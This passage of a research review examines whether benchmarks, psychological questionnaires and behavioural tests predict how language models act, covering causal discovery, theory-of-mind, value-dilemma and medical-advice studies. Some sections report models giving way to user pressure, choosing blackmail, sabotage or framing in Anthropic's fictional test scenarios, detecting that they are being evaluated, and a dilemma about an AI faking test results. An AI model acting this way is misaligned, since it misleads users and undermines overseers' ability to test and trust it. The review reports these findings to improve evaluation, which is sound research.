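| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner have indistinguishable scores under the OR rule but very different scores under the AND rule, so even a perfect score on one version of an acting task can be a poor predictor of performance on the other.

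Models look less like people when they only have to answer questions. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on 11 judgment tasks about two causes of one effect. Most of the models reasoned in a more rule-like way than people and did not show the typical human biases. Those biases did not include the preference for OR rules, so the findings are compatible with the blicket results, but a reader of this study alone would not have expected those results.

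Gaps are bigger on harder tasks that require acting. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) asked models to reconstruct a causal graph from observations and a limited number of interventions. On a 0–100% measure of how well the arrows matched, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, about the same as randomly drawn graphs (23.6%), although it had answered 79% of Clarke and colleagues' CLadder questions correctly without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and a classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%. Deb and colleagues describe their results as a calibration of the benchmark, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

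*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation of the experiments that websites run on their users. Each model had a budget for buying observations and experiments and had to find the direct causes of an outcome. The variable names were random strings, so background knowledge did not help. An ordinary statistical procedure solved 299 of 300 trials within the standard budget.

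The main difficulty is telling indirect causes from direct ones. Suppose that each unit of P adds two units to Q, and each unit of Q adds three to the outcome. Raising P by one then raises the outcome by six, although P isn't a direct cause. To discover that P is indirect, an agent must hold Q fixed while changing P, or make an equivalent statistical adjustment. Of six models compared on the same 15 problems, two ran about ten such controlled experiments per problem and the other four ran at most one. A small "flash" model found exactly the right causes in 93% of the problems, more than any of the larger "pro" models. One of the weakest models was right in 13%, although its experiments had settled hardly any of the possible causes, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that a model experimented well.

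Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, found that a model can also make correct predictions without a correct causal graph. In their simulated laboratory, an agent studies one crystal and predicts the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. With observations alone, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly in the six-variable version, but its causal graphs scored only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it could also intervene, it predicted 80% correctly and its graphs scored 0.80. It could predict well with a poor graph because the prediction requires only the equation for frequency, but someone who wanted to change the crystal, say by heating it, would need the graph.

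### False beliefs and small alterations

The unexpected-contents story is similar to the Sally-Anne story. For example, a tin labeled "tea" is full of buttons, and Priya, who has never seen the tin before, reads the label. The right answer to "What does she think is inside?" is tea.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on variations of such stories and concluded that they performed about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the stories that kept the same principles, and the models failed. In one version the container is transparent. If Priya's tin were a glass jar, the right answer would be buttons.

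That seems to show that the original test lacked validity, but the models may have failed for another reason. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step to find out where models go wrong. They concluded that models often fail to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. A model with this problem may be able to reason about beliefs and still fail to infer what Priya can see. The difference matters to a forecaster because an inability to reason about beliefs would affect every task involving them, while missing this inference would mainly affect tasks in which the model has to work out what people can perceive.

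Later models did better on the standard stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and surpassed them on irony, but warns that the tasks were probably in GPT-4's training data. The open-weight models in CogBattery still did worse than people on false-belief stories.

### From belief to action

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can infer what a person knows and whether it can use that inference to predict and judge the person's behavior. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story never mentions what Mary sees or believes. The model answers three two-option questions: whether Mary is likely to know about the mold, whether she will pay or report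 it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 62.5% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |

The best models of the time, along with GPT-5 in a later version of the study, answered more than 95% of the awareness questions correctly. Several of them, including GPT-5, scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the behavior questions. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered more than 80% of the behavior questions correctly (84.1%).

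Many of these scores are far below 50%, so the models weren't guessing. They consistently predicted that Mary would report the mold, even though they also answered that she didn't know about it. The awareness score also doesn't rank the models correctly on judgment. Ministral 8B beat Qwen 2.5 14B there by a wide margin, though probably only because it was answering roughly at random.

The applied questions do require more than inferring what Mary believes. A model may assume that the story mentions mold because somebody will find it. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying moldy chips is a mistake given the facts, even if Mary isn't to blame. But Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, released in 2025, so the size of the gap for the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

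### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes an argument close to Mitchell's, that a test can be valid for people and not for models. A test-taker's interpretation of a concept, such as the haiku, is the set of things they count as instances of it. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can expose their errors. For example, someone who thinks haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if any human interpretation that is correct on those questions is correct everywhere. This guarantee covers models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model that passes the keystone but misinterprets the concept elsewhere has what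 they call potemkin understanding, after the villages with fake façades.

The study used definitions as its initial test of understanding. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then classified examples, produced their own and edited given ones. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% at editing one. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means chance, so the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, did no better overall than several of the others. All seven models date from early 2025 or before.

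The claim that this pattern is foreign to human understanding holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it. That is plausible for haikus, but plenty of students can define iambic pentameter and not write a line of it, and it is hard to decide whether a Reddit post shows the sunk-cost fallacy even when you know the definition. So some of the failures may be due to how hard the applied tasks are.

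The definitions have a simpler weakness for forecasting. Nearly all of them were right, so the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. The awareness questions in SimpleToM have the same weakness for the best models. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score of 95% on a random sample of exam questions predicts about 95% on other questions from the same exam, but they object to extending that prediction to different tasks.

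### Telling the two readings apart

To find out why a model performs differently on direct and applied questions, a researcher would have to vary each part of the task separately, using the same models and new stories. Three extra versions of the Pringles example would help.

| Version | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The awareness question, with details changed so that Mary sometimes does know | The original awareness score overstated the ability |
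| The behavior question, with a sentence stating that Mary doesn't know about the mold | The model can't get from a belief to an action, even when it is given the belief |
| The behavior question, in a story where Mary has seen the mold | The difficulty has little to do with false beliefs |

If a model does well on all three and still fails the ordinary behavior question, it can reason about Mary's belief but doesn't do so unprompted. The applied task would then also require the model to consider her belief without a reminder, though a user could add one.

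Two of the causal studies have come close to this design by giving models the evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model the same records of blicket tests, including records from a program that always chose the most informative test. Under the AND rule, all the models did better with the program's records than with records of GPT-4o's exploration, so poor exploration was part of the problem. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, so the others also had trouble drawing the right conclusion from the evidence.

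Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, and it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems. With data from experiments in which the other variables were free to change, it succeeded in 9 of 15. Fifteen problems are too few to be sure of that difference, but 14 correct answers are good evidence that the model could interpret sound data. However, it did not produce sound data itself. Even when the researchers showed it the causal graph and asked only how large the effects were, it ran no controlled experiment in any of 15 attempts. These results fit the second reading much better, because a test of interpreting evidence would have measured that skill correctly but given a misleading forecast of how well the model runs experiments.

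Liu and colleagues also attribute 94.5% of all errors across the 13 models to how the models designed their experiments. This figure is less persuasive because they attribute each error to the first step that went wrong, and a model that never tests a possible cause has no results about that cause to misinterpret.

Supplying evidence can also change the task in other ways. In Samiei and colleagues' study, 69% of people who chose their own tests under the AND rule identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests and results. In a third group, who proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, 12% succeeded. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions, which raised its correct predictions from 48% to 90% in the four-variable version but made its causal graphs worse. Comparing scores on supplied and self-gathered evidence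 therefore tells us about the whole process of investigating, but subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate the skill of gathering evidence.

Instead of supplying the evidence, Liu and colleagues gave a written five-step procedure to three models that never ran controlled experiments. The models then ran about three to five controlled experiments per problem and solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem without the procedure, so the weaker models evidently lacked more than knowledge of what to do.

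## Personality and intention questionnaires as predictors of behavior

A model that can work out the right answer may still drop it when the user disagrees. Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. A bank buying a model would want to know how much risk the model takes with customers' money, and an employer would want to know whether it writes different references for men and women.

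Psychologists often measure personality and intentions by asking people about themselves. Giving a questionnaire to a language model costs almost nothing, so it would be convenient if the answers predicted behavior. Several studies have compared models' answers with the same models' behavior in other tasks. Almost none also tests how well benchmark scores predict that behavior, so the studies can show whether questionnaires predict behavior, but generally not whether they predict it better than benchmarks do.

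### Broad personality traits

The best-known personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The test-taker rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements aren't about particular situations, because a trait should affect behavior in many situations.

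Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation. In separate conversations, they tested the models on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion). Research on people suggests how each trait should relate to each behavior. For example, agreeable people conform more. About 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, but only 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Using the research on people to predict the direction of these links would therefore have been no better than guessing. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

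The questionnaire results looked sound in other ways. Models trained to follow instructions gave more consistent answers than versions without that training, and their traits correlated with self-regulation much as people's do. A tester who checked only these properties would probably have approved the questionnaire. But when Han and colleagues told models to play an agreeable character, the models rated themselves as far more agreeable while their sycophancy hardly changed.

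### Asking about one specific act

The questionnaire could be at fault. Even in people, a Big Five trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behavior. Stated intentions, which the theory of planned behavior uses to predict behavior, correlate with it at about 0.47 on average. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore based their questionnaires on this theory and wrote each statement about one strategy in one task. For example, the model rates four kinds of statements about using independent judgment on moral dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 7.

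- Attitude: using independent judgment would be a sensible choice for me.
- Subjective norm: there is an outside expectation that I use it.
- Perceived behavioral control: I am capable of using it consistently.
- Intention: I intend to use it consistently.

These statements are still signs of behavior rather than samples of it, but they are much closer to the behavior than an item like "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The study used four tasks, each with two strategies that the questionnaire could describe.

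| Behavior | Task | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds; one to three of the cards wipe out the round's winnings | Avoid losses, or seek gains |
| Sycophancy | Answer 52 moral dilemmas, then answer each again after the user suggests the opposite | Judge independently, or defer to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answer 30 knowledge questions and rate one's confidence, then rate it again | Match confidence to accuracy, or keep it stable |
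| Implicit bias | Sort words such as "peace" and "violence" under labels such as Black and White | Sort without bias, or sort fast and intuitively |

The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All are at least a year old, though Kocielnik and colleagues call them frontier models. Each model did every task with both strategies under 27 combinations of settings, such as the randomness of its output. This gave about 54 pairs of scores per model and task. One score in each pair measured how strongly the model endorsed a strategy, and the other measured how well its behavior matched that strategy.

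The correlations therefore describe how one model's answers and behavior vary together from run to run. They are not item-level predictions, because no one forecast the answer to a particular dilemma, nor model-level predictions, because they don't compare models.

### In one conversation and in two

In half of the runs, the model filled in the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation. In the other half, it did the task in a new conversation without the questionnaire, which is closer to real use. The table gives average correlations across the models, using the intention statements for every task except honesty, for which attitude predicted better.

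| Behavior | Best Big Five trait, same conversation | Planned behavior, same conversation | Planned behavior, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.66 |

(A positive number means that the questionnaire predicted behavior in the expected direction.)

When the specific questionnaire and the behavior test were given in the same conversation, the questionnaire predicted sycophancy as well as it does in people, and honesty better. It no longer predicted sycophancy when the two were given in separate conversations.

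The questionnaire itself changed the behavior. After answering questions about independent judgment, the models almost never gave way to the user. After questions about deferring when uncertain, they gave way on 43% of the dilemmas, and with no questionnaire in the conversation, on 55%. Nobody had told them to follow either strategy, but reading about one seems to have worked like a mild instruction. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from almost never giving way to doing so nearly every time. A safety tester who put the questionnaire and the dilemmas in one conversation would have concluded that these models resist pressure, when in ordinary use they give way.

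Even the Big Five questionnaire had such an effect, although none of its items are about moral dilemmas. After completing it, the models gave way on only 17%. They also turned over 13.2 cards per round in the card game, compared with 8.9 without a questionnaire first. The order of tests can therefore distort the results of any battery that runs them in one conversation.

The honesty result held in a new conversation, but mostly because of three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and the largest Qwen model had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the others had 0.15 or less. The two honesty strategies are also not true opposites, which makes a match with either one harder to interpret. Across all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations (0.65 and 0.66). Anyone using such a questionnaire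 would first have to check that it works for their particular model, which requires running the behavioral test that the questionnaire was meant to replace.

### Why implicit bias stayed predictable

Implicit bias has the most stable correlation between self-report and behavior in the study, and it is negative. Models that said they would sort words without bias sorted them in line with stereotypes. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and show it more as a result. They suggest that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes the associations they learned from text.

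The second suggestion is plausible, but the first needs more evidence than a negative correlation, because the scoring alone can produce one. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias at 7 and its intention to sort intuitively at 3, but gives stereotyped answers 90% of the time regardless of these ratings. Its behavior matches the first strategy 10% of the time and the second 90%. The intention with the higher rating has the lower match, so the correlation is negative even though the model's intentions have no effect on its bias.

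This seems close to what happened. The models' sorting hardly changed between conversations (the scores correlated 0.98) or between strategies, while their stated intentions changed a lot. Across matched runs under the two strategies, the difference in intention was only weakly related to the difference in bias (0.16). Models with stronger intentions overall were no more biased than the others.

A forecaster could use the negative correlation by reversing the questionnaire's predictions. But expecting stereotyped sorting from nearly every model would probably work about as well, so the questionnaire may not improve predictions here. This behavior was predictable because it stayed the same in every context.

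A few earlier lines of text can reverse a model's sycophancy, so testers can predict it only if they know the context. A questionnaire given in a separate conversation can't reveal that context.

### What persona prompts changed

Companies often give a model a persona. In another version of the experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 short persona descriptions, including a youth pastor who enjoys video games and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. If a persona gives a model a steadier identity, its answers in one conversation should better predict its behavior in the next.

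The personas made the answers steadier. The correlation between a model's intention scores in the two conversations was 0.53 when only the technical settings varied and 0.67 with personas. For openness, the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But the answers did not become better predictors of behavior in separate conversations. The correlation between planned and actual behavior rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty, and barely changed for the other two tasks. None of the nine models whose answers had failed to predict their behavior across conversations improved enough to count as predictable. A company that gives its assistant a cautious persona may therefore change how the assistant describes itself without changing the risks it takes.

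The figure of 0.01 also shows a weakness in the main comparison. Without personas, a model's Big Five scores varied from run to run almost entirely at random, so their correlations with behavior were almost certain to be near zero. The persona runs are a fairer test, at least for openness, which became reasonably stable. In those runs, openness correlated 0.21 with risk-taking within one conversation, but −0.08 with honesty and 0.09 with lack of bias. Broad traits probably do predict little, but there is less evidence for this than the original table suggests.

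### Telling one model from another

A buyer wants to know which of several models is the most biased or the most easily swayed, and most of the results so far don't address that. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that questionnaires can help in choosing between models, but they compared only eleven models, too few to settle the question. When they compared model averages, two of eight links between a Big Five trait and a behavior were significant. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks, as theory predicts, but models that rated themselves as more open were more biased, the reverse of what theory predicts.

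In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behavior in tasks that resemble real requests. Their main test compared models with one another.

| Questionnaire | Sample statement or topic | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." | Wording of reference letters for men and women |
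| Racism | Whether Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder | Neighborhoods recommended to Black and white users |
| Morality | "It can never be right to kill a human being." | Advice on everyday dilemmas |

The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), as people do, and most models answered reworded statements about as consistently as human respondents did. But many answers changed when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism questionnaire, so its score mostly reflected the order of the options.

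For all three subjects, the scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behavior. On sexism and racism, the models that had the best questionnaire scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but filled letters for female candidates with words about warmth and generosity, which can count against women in hiring. Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but showed more racial bias in recommending neighborhoods.

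This comparison included sixteen models, after one could not follow the task instructions. With so few models, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero, so the negative correlations are less certain than the absence of strong positive ones. Jung and colleagues also measured each attitude with only one task. A model may call a woman warm in a reference letter because it has learned how people write such letters, which is different from the hostility toward women that the sample statement concerns. Results from a broader set of tasks might have matched the questionnaire more closely.

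The paper's explanation for the mismatch is nevertheless convincing. A blunt statement about women or Black people is easy to recognize as sensitive, and developers have trained models to reject it. A request for a reference letter doesn't trigger that trained response. If this is right, the questionnaire mainly measures how a model handles obviously sensitive questions.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, gave 25 models a questionnaire designed for language models rather than borrowed from human psychology. Its 300 items were based on things that language models do and grouped under 12 proposed dimensions. This questionnaire didn't predict behavior either. The result makes it less likely that the problem is only that human traits don't fit machines, and more likely that the problem is asking models to describe themselves.

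Questionnaires also have little practical advantage over short behavioral tests, because both are cheap. The whole experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, with about 103,000 requests to 11 models, cost around $200. If a tendency shows up in a card game or a yes-or-no answer, a tester can observe it directly. A questionnaire would save much money only in place of long or dangerous tasks, and no one has shown that it predicts behavior in those.

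### Propensities beside abilities

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, infer a model's propensity from the questions it gets right and wrong, rather than from its descriptions of itself. A model can have too much or too little of a propensity, whereas in the usual statistical models of ability, more is always better. They therefore give each question an "ideal band", and a model is likely to succeed if its propensity lies inside it.

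Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. The chance of success is

*A* / [(1 + e^−*s*(*θ* − *l*)) × (1 + e^−*s*(*u* − *θ*))],

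where *θ* is the model's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the band, and *s* sets how steeply the curve falls. The constant *A* makes the chance exactly 1 in the middle of the band. With the study's formula for *s* and a basic slope of 1, a model at −1 always succeeds. One at 0 succeeds 90% of the time, one at 1 about 54% and one at 2 only 17%. If the upper end of the band moves off to infinity, the formula turns into the ordinary one for ability.

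GPT-4.1 rated the bands with written rubrics like those of ADeLe, for four propensities: caution about risk, introversion, answering beyond one's knowledge, and an artificial preference for red or blue. The researchers then told 12 models to show each propensity at seven strengths. For most models and propensities, the estimates correlated with the instructed strengths at 0.9 or more. This is good evidence that the method detects deliberately induced tendencies, but weaker evidence that it detects the milder ones models have by default.

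Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether propensities improve forecasts, using 360 questions about short texts, half of them unanswerable from the text. A model that tends to answer everything should fail on that half. For each model, they trained one random forest on ADeLe's 18 ratings and another on those ratings plus the propensity ratings. They ran a further test on six benchmarks from the ADeLe study.

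| Material | Average AUROC gain from propensity ratings |
|---|---|
| 360 answerable and unanswerable questions, neutral instructions | 0.020 |
| Six ADeLe benchmarks, new questions | 0.0015 |
| Six ADeLe benchmarks, one benchmark held out | 0.019 |

The gain was statistically significant on held-out benchmarks, where it appeared in 10 of the 12 models, but indistinguishable from zero on new questions from familiar benchmarks. Because the baseline already included detailed cognitive ratings, this is one of the few real tests of incremental validity in this area. The improvement on held-out benchmarks was small, less than half of ADeLe's own lead over a single difficulty rating.

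It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from propensities. As in the ADeLe study, the forest uses ratings of the questions, not an estimate of the model's own propensity, so the extra ratings may have helped only by describing the questions in more detail. On the 360 questions, adding all four propensities worked about as well as adding only the relevant one (0.693 and 0.689), although a preference for red or blue can hardly affect whether a text answers a question. A stricter test would use the propensity estimated from one set of questions to predict which models fail on another, and compare it with each model's plain error rate as a predictor.

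### Value priorities and harmful requests

Another way to avoid self-description is to make a model choose. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 stories in which an AI system has to pick one of two actions. In one story, the system discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. A language model labeled the values behind each action, such as truthfulness for one and protection for the other. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and the 16 values are ranked from these wins, much as chess players are ranked from game results.

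The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their stated values but first in their choices. Across all 16 values, the stated and chosen rankings correlated −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, so the stated rankings did not predict the chosen ones, even in reverse. The models' choices were also more consistent across subject areas than their stated values were across wordings.

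Chiu and colleagues then tested whether the rankings predicted results on HarmBench, a safety test of whether models help with harmful requests, such as those about cybercrime or biological weapons. None of the dilemmas concerned this kind of misuse. Across 28 models, six of the 16 values correlated significantly with the HarmBench score, where higher means safer.

| Value that the model ranks highly | Correlation with safety on HarmBench |
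|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

This is the best evidence so far that a test of dispositions can predict behavior on a different safety test. Six of the 16 values were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. However, the six are not independent findings, because a win for one value is a loss for another. The estimates are also imprecise, since with 28 models, a measured correlation of 0.51 could easily reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

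A bigger gap is that the study has no baseline and doesn't control for model family, size or any general index. Heavy safety training may teach a developer's models both to protect privacy in stories and to refuse harmful requests. The values would then predict HarmBench scores only because both reflect the amount of safety training, and the developer's name or an older safety benchmark might predict the scores just as well. The study therefore shows that the values predict HarmBench scores (predictive validity), but not that they improve on simpler predictors (incremental validity).

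The same paper reports that values predict risky behavior within the dilemmas. For instance, the risk of power-seeking was 78% lower when truthfulness supported an action. This is not really a forecast, because the values and the risks are two labels for the same action. Later research that uses the dilemmas to evaluate training methods has the same problem. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) computes both a value ranking and a misalignment score (how often a model picks a risky action when there is one) from a single set of choices, so agreement between the two doesn't confirm either.

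### Training on cases like the test

Models describe themselves unreliably, but behavioral tests can also lose their predictive value if developers train a model on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with fictional scenarios in which an AI system can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

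The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well, and misbehavior on the test fell to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which look for bad conduct in many other situations.

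They then tried different training material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but is never tempted itself. This produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much material, and the resulting model also did best overall in the audits.

So two models can score nearly the same on a behavioral test but behave differently elsewhere, depending on how they got the score. Anthropic saw this in its released models as well. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. Yet in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Buyers can rarely check how a model got its score, because developers seldom publish what they trained it on.

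This study measures behavior with audits, which are also simulations run by Anthropic. The finding that scores don't carry over from one simulation to another is still informative, because real use is probably less like the scenarios than the audits are. Small details of a scenario also affected behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so a company that renames the model in its own product might see worse behavior than the test suggests.

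Both models that the researchers retrained predate Anthropic's publication of these scenarios, so neither could have learned about them from the report. Later models may have been trained on it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. This makes both questionnaires and behavioral tests less reliable, because a model that detects a test may act differently outside it.

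## Medicine and office work as tests of prediction in deployment

Once a model is in use, the outcome also depends on the people who use it. A patient may leave out an important symptom, and a doctor may accept a wrong answer. Benchmarks and cognitive tests usually measure the model alone, so it is hard to predict outcomes in real use from either.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Bean, who is at Oxford, also led the review of 445 benchmark papers. Each participant read a description of a health problem as though it were their own, chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of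 care for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Three groups discussed the problem with a language model. One used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers, with at most two from any one person. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios directly.

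| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In all three groups, fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% identified the right level of care. The control group identified the right level of care about as often. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, but it still named one less than half the time.

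The first of the models' two losses in accuracy came in the conversation, where they mentioned a relevant condition much less often than when they had the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. Only seven of those participants later added more. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

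The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

The drop from about 95% to under 35% probably overstates the loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors anyone who names many conditions, as a model may do. The question about level of care allowed only one answer, and accuracy on it fell less, from an average of 56.3% to under 44.2%. For Llama 3, this smaller drop was not statistically significant.

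Doctors also have some trouble telling when to rely on a model. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 study, assess skin problems and were not warned that some of the model's answers were wrong. They became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. A model's own accuracy is a good predictor of how accurate its users will be with its help only if they can tell which answers to reject.

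### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with the success rate of the people who had used that model, making 30 comparisons across three models and ten scenarios. The models' exam accuracy was higher than their users' success rate in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing the level of care, and exam accuracy and user success were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

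Noise may explain some of the missing correlation. Each scenario had between six and 40 exam questions, and with only six, a single answer changes the score by 17 percentage points. But there is also good reason to expect exam questions to predict poorly here. They measure medical knowledge, and the models had enough of it to name a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they were given the full scenario.

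The other test replaced the human participants with simulated patients. In each of 300 conversations, GPT-4o played someone without medical knowledge, read a scenario and asked one of the three models for help. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied far too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care in all ten conversations or in none.

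| Model | Slope, level of care | Slope, relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes measure how much real participants' success rose as simulated participants' success rose. For conditions, there was no sign of a relationship. For the level of care, the paper calls the relationship weak, which may understate it. A slope of 0.33 means that real users of GPT-4o did about 33 percentage points better in a scenario that simulated patients always got right than in one they always got wrong. That would be useful to know, though with ten scenarios per model the true figure could be much lower.

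The researchers preregistered the experiment with people, publishing their plan in advance, but they added the exam questions and simulated patients afterward. Both comparisons also concern which scenarios go badly, not which model is best for patients. Three models are too few to show whether a benchmark can pick the best one, although the limited evidence isn't encouraging. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions by itself but the best in conversation, though that lead could be chance.

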